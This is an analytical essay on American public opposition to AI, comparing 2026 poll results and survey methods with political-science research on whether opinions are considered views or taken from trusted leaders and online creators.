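# Public opposition to AI: considered views, second-hand opinions and opinion cascades

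## What polls show about opposition to AI, and what is in dispute

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) takes several forms. Some people view AI negatively in general, some think companies are developing it too fast, and some object to the data centres that run it. A person can hold any one of these opinions without the others. Most of the polling comes from the United States, where far more adults in 2026 view AI negatively than positively. Opinion elsewhere seems warmer. In 2025, 59% of respondents around the world expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier, according to Stanford data quoted in the Axios article *An AI hate wave is here*.

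The meaning of the American answers is in dispute. On one reading, most of the opposition is a considered view, or settled judgement. People have used chatbots, seen fake videos and read about layoffs, have weighed all that against what AI does for them, and would keep their opinion if they learned more. On the other reading, most opponents took their opinion from a politician, a journalist, an online creator or a friend, and hold it because that person does. Such a second-hand opinion may be reasonable (nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes cancer got the belief from doctors, not from the data), but it could change if the people it came from changed their minds.

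Polls can establish how much opposition to AI there is, when it appeared and among whom, but a headline figure such as 52% cannot show whether those views are considered or second-hand.

### How to read the polls

The more trustworthy polls use a probability sample. The pollster draws households at random from a list that covers nearly the whole country, so that each has a known chance of selection, and then contacts them by post, by telephone and sometimes at the door. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, recruits from a list covering about 97% of American households. Other polls are opt-in, meaning that anyone can sign up, and the pollster weights the volunteers to match the population on traits such as age and education.

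Weighting cannot fix every problem with a poll's sample. Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison for the research site Our World in Data, and gave an example of why. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew Research Center put the question to a probability sample, 3% did. But opt-in polls are not always so far off. YouGov, which runs an opt-in panel, found in July 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, the same share Pew Research Center (2026) had found in February.

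A poll's margin of error measures only the chance error from sampling. For a share near half, it is about 1.96 × √(0.25 × d ÷ n), where n is the number of respondents and d, the design effect, accounts for the precision lost to weighting. For the summer survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), n is 1,320 and d is 1.67, which gives 3.5 points either way. A change between two polls has a wider margin than either poll, because chance affects both. Two polls with margins of 1.8 points each, the figure for Pew's latest, can easily differ by 2.5 points when nobody has changed their mind. The margin doesn't cover errors caused by question wording or by people not responding, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) had a response rate of 10.3%.

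The difference between repeated cross-sections and panel studies matters most for the dispute about AI. In a repeated cross-section, the pollster asks new people each time and compares the totals. In a panel study, the same people answer twice, so the pollster can see who changed their answers. (Pollsters also call their standing pool of respondents a panel. Pew draws on such a pool, but its AI trend is a series of totals.) A rise in a total from 50% to 52% could mean that 2% of people changed their minds, or that 20% dropped the opinion while 22% adopted it.

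In Annenberg's surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% in early spring 2026 to 39% in summer. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the average fall was 1.4 points. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, and even the 1.4-point fall is a net figure, in which people who switched in opposite directions cancel out.

### How many Americans are negative about AI

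Roser compares five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. Pew Research Center (2026), Annenberg and Gallup offered a middle answer, Gallup in its yearly survey with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). There was no middle answer in the telephone poll in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) or in the Ipsos survey behind ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

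| Survey, 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
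| ABC News, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five polls, but the size of the lead depends heavily on which answers people could choose from. The ratio is almost six to one in Pew's poll and less than one and a half to one in ABC's. Gallup and Quinnipiac are the most useful to compare, because both asked about harm and good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and its negative share is 16 points higher than Gallup's and its positive share 25 points higher. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys also differ in month, in method and in whether they asked about daily life. Still, it suggests that people who choose the middle answer, half of respondents in Gallup's survey, do not lean towards opposition when they have to pick a side. Strong views were more often negative in the ABC poll, where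 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

Wording seems to matter less when polls ask about the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace about right. Pew found nearly the same share, 63%, saying "too quickly" in February, although it also let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

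Roser's title slightly overstates the case by claiming a negative lead however the question is asked. The ABC poll found a 15-point negative lead, but when it also asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, they split 50% good to 49% bad. On health care, Quinnipiac's respondents split 45% harm to 43% good. On medical research, Annenberg found that 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. Naming a product also changes the answer. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, "good" led by 48% to 28% in July 2025, but by only 41% to 40% in December.

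People also think of different things when a pollster asks about "AI". When Pew asked which type came to mind first, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos.

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser took this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but people can be concerned about a possibility without having a view on how large the risk is. In the ABC poll, 33% rated the risk of human extinction as "high".

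One 2026 result strongly conflicts with these findings. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reported that 70% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous autumn, based on an online Harris Poll sample of 1,000. The document gives the same two percentages for AI's effect on product innovation, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. Either way, the result is weak evidence against five probability surveys.

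### Whether 2026 brought a wave

In May 2026 Axios reported a "hate wave" against AI, citing YouGov figures in which negative views had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. In September YouGov again reported rising concern, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the national totals in Pew's series, given in full in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), provide little support for this account.

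| Pew, % of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| *More concerned, by age:* | | | | | | |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
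| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but it used the same wording in the two surveys that showed this rise. Most of the rise came from the group who were equally concerned and excited, which shrank by ten points. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% to 47% while concern fell by two points, so concern did not simply track how much people were hearing.

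Total concern has stayed flat, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Over three years, a quarter of the under-30 group ages out and younger people replace them. For this replacement alone to produce a 13-point rise, concern would have to be 52 points higher among the newcomers than among the people who left, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

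In the Bentley-Gallup series, by contrast, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. During the decline, Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, observed that concern about AI's harmfulness had fallen as Americans grew more familiar with it (Bentley University, 2024). The share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI has since grown from 64% in 2024 to 70%, but concern rose again anyway. It rose most among under-30s, whose "more harm" share went from 27% in 2024 to 36% and then 47%.

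The Gallup and Pew series are more similar than they seem. Both are at almost exactly the same level in 2026 as in 2023, and both show young adults turning sharply negative. They differ in the years between, when Gallup's numbers dipped deeply and Pew's barely dipped.

Gallup asks about AI in a survey about business, which may partly explain the result. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who see businesses as a positive force also fell this year, from 65% to 61%. Some of the decline in opinion of AI could therefore reflect a lower opinion of the companies that sell it.

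Most of the difference between the Pew and Gallup results is probably because Pew asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks them to judge it. Quinnipiac's breakdown by self-rated knowledge shows that these two measures can move in opposite directions. Among people who feel they know a great deal about AI, 50% are very concerned and 54% expect it to do more harm than good in daily life. Those who feel they know hardly anything are less likely to be very concerned (31%) but more likely to expect more harm than good (61%).

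Other polls fit this explanation. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more to hurt society than to help it rose from 44% to 52% in AP-NORC's polls. In Quinnipiac's, the share saying AI would do "more harm than good" in daily life rose from 44% to 55%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Yet in the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 47% were concerned about AI's effect on how people get information, down from 52% in 2024, a fall small enough to be chance. So the wave the press reported was real, but it was a change in people's verdicts on AI, and their worry had risen three years earlier.

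### What each reading predicts

Both readings fit all of this. In 2023, millions of people may have tried a capable chatbot for the first time and drawn their own conclusions, or journalists and executives may have begun to warn them. Young adults may have soured on AI because they are looking for their first jobs, or because of what they watch online.

The interpretations differ on what should change opinion next. If most opposition is a considered view, the same people should give similar answers months apart, and the best case for AI should persuade few of them. Shifts in opinion should follow events people experience themselves, such as layoffs, and appear in both parties. At least some voters should also be willing to give up something else they want for this issue.

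If opposition were mostly second-hand, by contrast, people would change sides when a politician or creator they trusted did. The parties' supporters would diverge, or even swap positions, as their leaders took sides. Many individuals would switch back and forth while the overall level of opposition stayed steady. Few would rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote, and a competing worry could make them stop thinking about it.

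Stability is weaker evidence of a considered view than it seems. A second-hand opinion can last for decades if the people it came from don't change their minds, and a considered view should change when the facts do. The most informative cases are therefore those where people's own experience conflicts with what someone they trust says, as when a party leader praises AI to supporters who have just lost work to it.

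## What makes an opinion considered, stable or strong

Whether an opinion is considered, stable or strong depends on at least six separate properties, and an opinion can have almost any of them without the rest. Two people who tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good may differ in how much they have read about it, whether they vote on the issue, and whether they think about it at all between polls. Disputes over whether opposition to AI is "shallow" tend to miss these differences by placing such people on a single scale from flimsy to firm.

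An informed opinion rests on accurate facts. A weighed opinion is one that a person has compared with the best reasons on the other side. An opinion is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again months later, and resistant if it survives counter-arguments. A person with a moral conviction sees a position as a matter of right and wrong, and holds it whatever the costs and benefits. An opinion is salient if the issue matters to the person compared with other issues, perhaps enough to affect their vote.

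Psychologists use "attitude strength" to mean what makes an attitude last and have effects (*Attitude Strength*, 2023). *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* (Juranek and Pochwatko, 2026) lists four objective signs of strength: stability, resistance to change, how quickly the attitude comes to mind, and how much it influences related thoughts and behaviour. It also lists two subjective signs, certainty and a perceived moral basis. A person's attitude could show all six signs even if they had never considered an opposing argument.

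So a strong opinion need not be a considered view, as some hard cases show.

A man who turned against AI at twelve because of a film, and has given the same answer ever since, has a stable opinion. A panel study would count him among the most settled opponents. His opinion may also be resistant, if only because he changes the subject when someone disagrees. But he has never examined it, and nobody, including him, knows whether he would still hold it if he did.

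A woman might refuse to use chatbots because she thinks wasting water is wrong and believes that each question uses a bathtub of it. That is a vast overestimate, so her moral conviction about chatbots depends on a mistake. If she learned the real figure and dropped her objection, she would have changed her opinion of chatbots but kept her principle about waste. If she kept boycotting them anyway, water was probably not her main reason.

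People can also reach a better opinion by copying someone else than by thinking for themselves. Suppose a man opposes an AI tool at his local hospital because a friend who tested it says, correctly, that it misses fractures. His second-hand opinion is correct, even though he couldn't explain the fault and has weighed at most his friend's track record.

Salience, the priority people give an issue, is also separate from how carefully they have thought about it. An economist might study AI for a year, conclude that it does harm on balance, and still vote on the cost of housing. If voters rank AI low among their priorities, that is good evidence that it has little political force, but much weaker evidence that they haven't thought about it.

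### Converse's case that many answers are empty

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many survey respondents have no opinion at all. He used a panel study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. Judging from roll-call votes, Converse thought that about 90% of congressmen would take the same positions after two years.

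People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If the people who switched sides had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because opinions had less time to drift. Converse concluded that only two simple models could produce this pattern. In one, people deliberately change sides at every interview, which he dismissed as nonsensical. In the other, which he called the "black and white" model, a hard core never changes its answer and everyone else answers at random. The random answers are nonattitudes, given by people who have no settled opinion on the question but politely pick an option anyway.

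The share of people with stable opinions could be much smaller than the share who give the same answer twice. Suppose a share *s* of people always repeat their answer and the rest toss a coin. The share who take the same side twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals thirteen in twenty, or 65%, when *s* is 30%. The other 70% would have no opinion, but half of them would still give the same answer in any two interviews.

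Converse tested the model on the question he thought most likely to fit it, whether government or private industry should handle things like housing and electric power. The question was abstract, and little had happened in those years to change the mind of anyone who had a real opinion. The fit was "virtually perfect". Other questions fitted somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small "third force" of people who had really changed sides. Much of the argument therefore depends on one question, which he had chosen because it was an extreme case.

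He thought the public was divided into "issue publics", groups who care about one subject and have real opinions on it while ignoring most others. None of the issue publics for the eight issues he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for housing and power included under 20%. Opinions were most stable on race and jobs, and less stable on subjects more remote from everyday life. If AI follows the same pattern, people's answers about their own jobs should be steadier than their answers about the pace of AI development, which few can observe.

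### Whether the questions were to blame

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) applied a different model to Converse's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A person with a fixed opinion still has to fit it to a vaguely worded question and a handful of response options, and may choose "agree" one year and "not sure" the next. Achen estimated that this measurement error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. His model also explains why the older answers predicted as well as the newer ones. If opinions are fixed and each interview adds its own random error, an answer's age doesn't affect how well it predicts later answers.

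Converse had answered this objection in advance. He wrote that politicians were fighting over these very questions, so people's trouble in answering them was informative. He also found that respondents who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty, so the same questions evidently worked for people who cared. However, Achen pointed out that Converse had needed to revise his questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple wording made them so hard to answer. That weakens Converse's finding that congressmen's opinions fit together better than the public's.

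If vague wording adds random noise to every answer, the remedy is to ask several questions and average them. Suppose that 40% of the variation in answers to one question reflects lasting differences between people and 60% is noise. The question then has a reliability of 0.4. When a pollster averages ten such questions, the lasting part stays at 0.4, but independent errors partly cancel and the noise falls to a tenth of its size, 0.06. The reliability of the average is 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.87. In general, for *k* questions that each have reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

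reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

So people's answers can look quite stable when averaged over ten questions, even if their answers to each question look unstable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged answers in this way in American surveys and concluded that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy such as economics.

The method also applies to AI. Juranek and Pochwatko gave a 12-statement questionnaire on AI to 332 Polish adults recruited online. Its reliability, measured by how well answers to the different statements agreed with one another, was 0.94. Applying the formula in reverse gives a reliability of roughly 0.57 for a single statement, so a single poll question about AI may contain a great deal of noise even when people's overall attitude is clear. The 0.94 only measures agreement within one sitting, so we can't infer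 from it whether the same people would answer the same way six months later.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, accepted that averaging makes opinions look steadier but disputed the explanation. Averaging reduces random noise from any source, including people who really do waver. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between people's earlier and later positions on economic policy rose from 0.43 with one question to 0.61 with four. (The formula gives 0.75 for four interchangeable questions. Either the four measured somewhat different things, or some opinions really moved in four years.)

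Freeder and colleagues tested whether people's answers changed because the questions were vague or because their opinions wavered. Everyone had answered the same questions, so if the wording were the main problem, everyone's answers should have been about equally unstable. The researchers grouped respondents by whether they could say, in both interviews, which party or candidate stood further to the left on each issue. Across American and British panels with four economic questions, the average correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.82 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.34 among people who did so on none. Even after averaging, the second group's answers were only weakly related to their earlier ones.

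People who know where the parties stand also tend to have more extreme views, which can inflate the correlation between their answers over time, but their answers were also more stable by other measures. The same person also gave steadier answers on issues where they knew the parties' positions than on issues where they did not, so a general trait such as attentiveness can't be the whole explanation. Freeder and colleagues estimated that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

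Some researchers dispute this estimate. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which used American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, found a surprising degree of stability at every level of political sophistication. Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in answers is random error. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* put it at 23%, while Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, wrote that it was typically half or more. Zaller, whose own theory is at stake, later accepted that correcting for error makes attitudes look substantially more stable. But in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) wrote that the question of what people mean by their answers was "a long way from being resolved".

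The evidence seems to rule out both extreme positions. Averaging would not help as much as it does if most people were answering at random, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.34 would not be so large if bad wording were the main problem. Most people seem to have leanings, but many of these are too weak to determine how they answer a particular question.

Freeder and colleagues also found, more importantly for the dispute about AI, that people who knew the parties' positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. Some of them surely cared about an issue first and chose a party to match, though Freeder and colleagues take no side on how common that is. People who had copied their party's position would look just as stable as long as that position didn't change. Achen cites a related argument by W. Lance Bennett that a lack of information may itself lead citizens to develop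 stable opinions, because it leaves them open to leaders' symbolic appeals.

### How an unchanged mind gives changing answers

Zaller and Feldman dropped the assumption, shared by Converse and Achen, that a person with an opinion has one fixed position. They began with a 1980 panel in which only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to a question six months later, when about 30% would have done so by chance. They proposed that most people have a mixture of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, and answer a pollster using whichever ones come to mind.

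Zaller developed this into the receive-accept-sample model. People first receive messages about an issue, and those who pay more attention to it receive and understand more of them. People then accept or reject each message. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, explains that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who follows politics closely will therefore reject arguments from the other side, while someone who doesn't may accept arguments from both. When a pollster asks for their opinion, people sample the considerations that come to mind most easily, often the ones they have thought about recently, and average them into an answer.

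Suppose 60% of the considerations in a person's mind count against AI and 40% count for it, and she answers an interviewer by drawing three at random and going with the majority. The chance that all three are against is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are against is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so she says "against" about 65% of the time. Even if her considerations stay the same between two interviews, the chance that she gives the same answer in both is 0.648² + 0.352², or about 54%, barely above the 50% expected from tossing a coin each time.

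If a pollster interviewed 1,000 people like her twice, about 648 would say "against" each time, and a newspaper would report that opinion was steady, even though about 456 of the 1,000 would have switched sides. The other 54% would have repeated their answer. More thought would make answers a little more stable, since someone with the same mixture who drew eleven considerations would repeat her answer 63% of the time. A more one-sided mixture would make a much bigger difference. Someone with 90% of her considerations against, drawing three, would repeat her answer 95% of the time.

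The random draw is a simplification. A week of news about layoffs would bring the same considerations to many people's minds at once, and the poll total would move even though nobody had learned anything new or changed their mind. Some swings in opinion about AI could happen this way.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory in 1987 by asking people what had gone through their minds as they answered, in two interviews a month apart. Among those whose remarks all pointed the same way, between 87% and 96% repeated their answer, depending on the issue. Among those whose remarks were evenly split, between 50% and 59% did. (The evenly split groups were tiny, with between 7 and 11 people in each, so only the broad pattern is reliable.)

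A teacher interviewed in May emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. This was common, and Zaller and Feldman found that how conflicted people seemed in a single interview barely predicted whether they would change their answer. A poll that asks people once how sure they are of their view of AI is therefore a poor test of whether they will keep it.

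On Converse's account, a person who changes sides has no opinion, but on Zaller and Feldman's, she may have thought hard and found strong reasons on both sides. If a question makes her choose one, she will answer differently on different days. Someone who has concluded that AI is bad for artists and good for patients has a considered view, even if she can't say consistently whether AI is good or bad for society. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible* argues more generally that "citizens have attitudes but not preferences", meaning that their values and beliefs are meaningful but too incomplete to settle most policy questions. A person may therefore sincerely dislike AI and have no settled opinion about a particular law.

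Stable answers are also ambiguous, because people can arrive at the same one-sided set of considerations in different ways. One person may have examined both sides and found one of them weak, while another may have rejected everything that came from the other party. The two would look equally stable and well informed in a poll. Zaller later described ideological thinking in the United States as "conventional and mechanical", and observed that the best-informed partisans agree most closely with their party across issues that have no logical connection, such as abortion and taxes.

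Masaryk University's *Two Broad, Basic Information Processing Models in Political Science* describes a rival account of how people answer, called the online model. In this model, people update an overall judgement whenever they meet new information, store the judgement, and often forget what it was based on. A person who has read fifty articles about AI might then remember only one poor reason for opposing it. If this is right, someone who can't explain a view may still have weighed it.

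Zaller has also come to think that his theory leaves out important opinions, including some that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. He notes that partisans, by contrast, often repeat their party's line to pollsters but give it little weight when they vote. He calls such opinions "more than non-attitudes, but less than real demands".

### Observable tests for a considered view

Nobody can watch a person weigh reasons, so any test has to be indirect, and each can give a misleading result.

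1. The same people give similar answers months apart, when the pollster averages several questions. Ambivalent people may fail this test after careful thought, and people with a second-hand opinion may pass it. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) raises a further problem: repeated interviews may themselves prompt people to reflect on the topic.

2. Answers survive changes in the wording and order of questions. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among people whom the pollster had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. A considered view should move much less than that.

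3. People can state a good reason on the other side and explain why it does not persuade them. Failure is weak evidence, since they may have kept the judgement and forgotten the reasons. Success is stronger evidence if it recurs in a second interview.

4. The best case for AI persuades few opponents, but correcting a false fact changes the minds of those whose opinion depended on it. Both halves matter. Someone whom no fact could move has a strong opinion, and perhaps a moral conviction, but does not pass.

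5. People keep their opinion when a politician, creator or friend they trust changes sides. Experiments on party cues work this way, and this test does most to separate considered views from second-hand ones. Some movement is still compatible with a considered view, because a well-informed person's change of mind is itself a piece of evidence.

6. Opinions respond to what happens to people. Those who lose work to AI, or get a correct diagnosis from it, should shift accordingly, whichever party they support.

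7. People accept a cost for their position, such as a higher bill or a vote for a candidate they otherwise like less. This mostly measures salience and strength. A considered view of low salience would fail, and an unexamined moral conviction would pass.

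## How people take opinions from communicators they trust

In 1940 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, each month during the presidential campaign to learn how they chose a candidate. The researchers expected newspapers and radio to influence votes, but few voters changed sides, and those who decided late often credited a conversation. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they proposed that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to less attentive friends, relatives and workmates. Sociologists call this the two-step flow of communication.

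Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld looked more closely at the second step in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. They asked the women about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and tried to trace who had advised whom. They found opinion leaders in every social class, but most led on only one subject, so a woman whose neighbours copied her clothes usually had no special influence on their politics.

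Researchers have since revised the theory. Most people hear of major events directly from the media, so opinion leaders mainly help them decide what to think of the news. Opinion leaders also seek advice, often from one another, and an opinion may pass through many people before it reaches a voter. The Ohio study's measure of influence was also weak. The study identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to persuade someone or whether anyone had asked for their advice, without observing whether they changed anyone's mind.

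### What online creators change

Many people now get news second-hand from strangers online. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Pew finding that 37% of Americans under 30 regularly got news from online creators, as did 26% of those aged 30 to 49. Followers often feel that they know a creator who doesn't know them, a one-sided bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. Of the high-profile creators who cover news, 77% have never worked for a news organisation.

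To measure creators' influence, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and randomly assigned them to groups. They recommended that one group follow five progressive political commentators. They recommended to a second group five creators who mostly covered subjects such as food and fashion but occasionally made videos on policy, also from a progressive angle. A placebo group got recommendations for five creators who avoided politics. Some people in each group could also earn $20 for passing each of nine quizzes on the videos. Without the quizzes, most participants watched little, so the main results concern people who could earn the money. They reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator over more than four months.

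Both kinds of progressive creator moved their followers' policy views to the left. Around the election, these followers were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the placebo group. If opinions form a bell curve, a shift of that size turns a 50–50 split into 54–46. Followers also shifted donations from conservative to liberal causes by around ten percentage points. Those who followed the political commentators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. None of the creators measurably changed whether people voted or protested.

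Part of the gap arose because the placebo group moved to the right. The researchers think the quizzes caused this by leading people to spend more time on social media when conservative content was doing well there.

About 77% of the commentators' videos were political, compared with 20% of the lifestyle creators'. Yet the two groups changed policy views by similar amounts, so each political video from a lifestyle creator probably had more effect. Participants rated the lifestyle creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt connected to the creators they followed. That last result is only suggestive, because trust was not randomly assigned, and people who were ready to agree with a creator may have trusted them more for that reason. Still, trust earned by talking about food seems able to carry over to policy, which one would not expect from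 Katz and Lazarsfeld's findings.

These effects may understate creators' influence in ordinary life, because long-standing fans, who chose their creators, should have stronger bonds with them than people who were paid to start following strangers. But they may also overstate it, because participants took quizzes on what they watched and few fans do. Chmel and colleagues also mention a month-long experiment by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), who found no change in college students' attitudes. Kim and York (2025) found that when some Instagram influencers suddenly turned political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began, their loyal followers disengaged.

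### Evidence that people follow their leaders

A creator who discusses a policy gives followers both a position and some reasons, and either could change their minds. Researchers try to separate the two effects by using cues, which are signals of where a party, group or person stands. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a very generous welfare programme or a very harsh one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen added that one party in Congress supported the programme, students backed whatever their own party backed, and the content made almost no difference. Students who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as the rest.

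The students didn't think they had done this. They attributed their opinions mainly to the details of the programme, and thought that party had more influence on other people. If opponents of AI are similar, asking them for their reasons won't establish where their opinions came from. Someone who took their opinion from a politician might sincerely give jobs or water as the reason.

Cohen's students were reacting to programmes they had just read about. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz looked for the same behaviour in real campaigns. Voters tend to agree with the politicians they support. This could be because they chose politicians who shared their views, or because they adopted the views of politicians they already supported. Lenz used panel studies to test these explanations, focusing on voters who learned the candidates' positions between interviews.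 If voters chose candidates for their policies, those who discovered that they disagreed with their candidate should have switched to the other one. Most kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the policy.

During the American election of 2000, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As voters learned that Bush supported the idea and Al Gore opposed it, they tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found that voters judged performance more independently, turning against politicians who did poorly, especially on the economy.

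Leaders usually endorse policies that fit their party's ideology, so it is hard to tell whether a supporter is following the leader or the ideology. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) separated the two by studying Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, abortion and guns. They told some respondents that Trump held the liberal position on an issue, told others that he held the conservative one, and did not mention him to a control group. The respondents most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics.

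Some respondents may only have been expressing support for Trump. *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university, BYU, quotes a question that stated Trump's support for a minimum wage above $10 and then asked, "How about you?" A loyal supporter could agree without changing their mind about wages.

Real reversals by parties are better evidence, but researchers rarely have a survey running when one happens. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping to catch a reversal, and caught two. Major parties suddenly backed a plan to halve a widely used unemployment insurance programme, and later a plan to abolish a popular early-retirement scheme. According to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, the Danish Liberal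 Party, then the prime minister's party, changed its position on both.

After each reversal, the parties' supporters moved by around 15 percentage points compared with similar people whose party had not changed its position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, even though the cuts could affect their own incomes. In one case, the interviews before and after the announcement were less than two months apart, so there was little time for anything else to change their minds. But the parties also gave reasons for their reversals, and their supporters probably heard those reasons more often than other people did. The 15 points therefore measure everything a party can do to change opinion, including argument.

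Self-interest does seem to limit the influence of party cues. In *Party over pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard studied a Danish dispute over the pay and working conditions of public employees. Party cues changed the employees' opinions at least as much as they had changed people's opinions in earlier studies, but did not lead the employees to oppose their own interests. If the same is true of AI, a party leader could soften the opposition of supporters who had lost work to it, but would struggle to make them welcome it.

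### Evidence that arguments matter too

Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments similar to Cohen's and reached a different conclusion. About 6,200 American adults read a news article that gave the parties' positions on a health-care policy and explained in some detail what the policy would do. The policy's content affected their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. Bullock added that people rarely have even a little information about policies, so this result describes what they do when they get some.

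Cohen's and Bullock's results are hard to reconcile completely. They may differ because Cohen studied small groups of students, while Bullock studied thousands of adults and gave them a long description of the policy. The relative effects of party endorsement and policy content also depend partly on how much the researcher varies each one, but this is a less likely explanation because Cohen's two welfare programmes were very different.

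People are also less likely to follow their party when they can see what a policy means for the things they care about. In an experiment described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Democrats would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which one their party backed. They became less willing to follow the party once they learned that a sales tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people. Party cues also had less influence when a policy's ideological direction was obvious. Two researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but that encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference (NOMIS Foundation, *Policy over party*, 2026).

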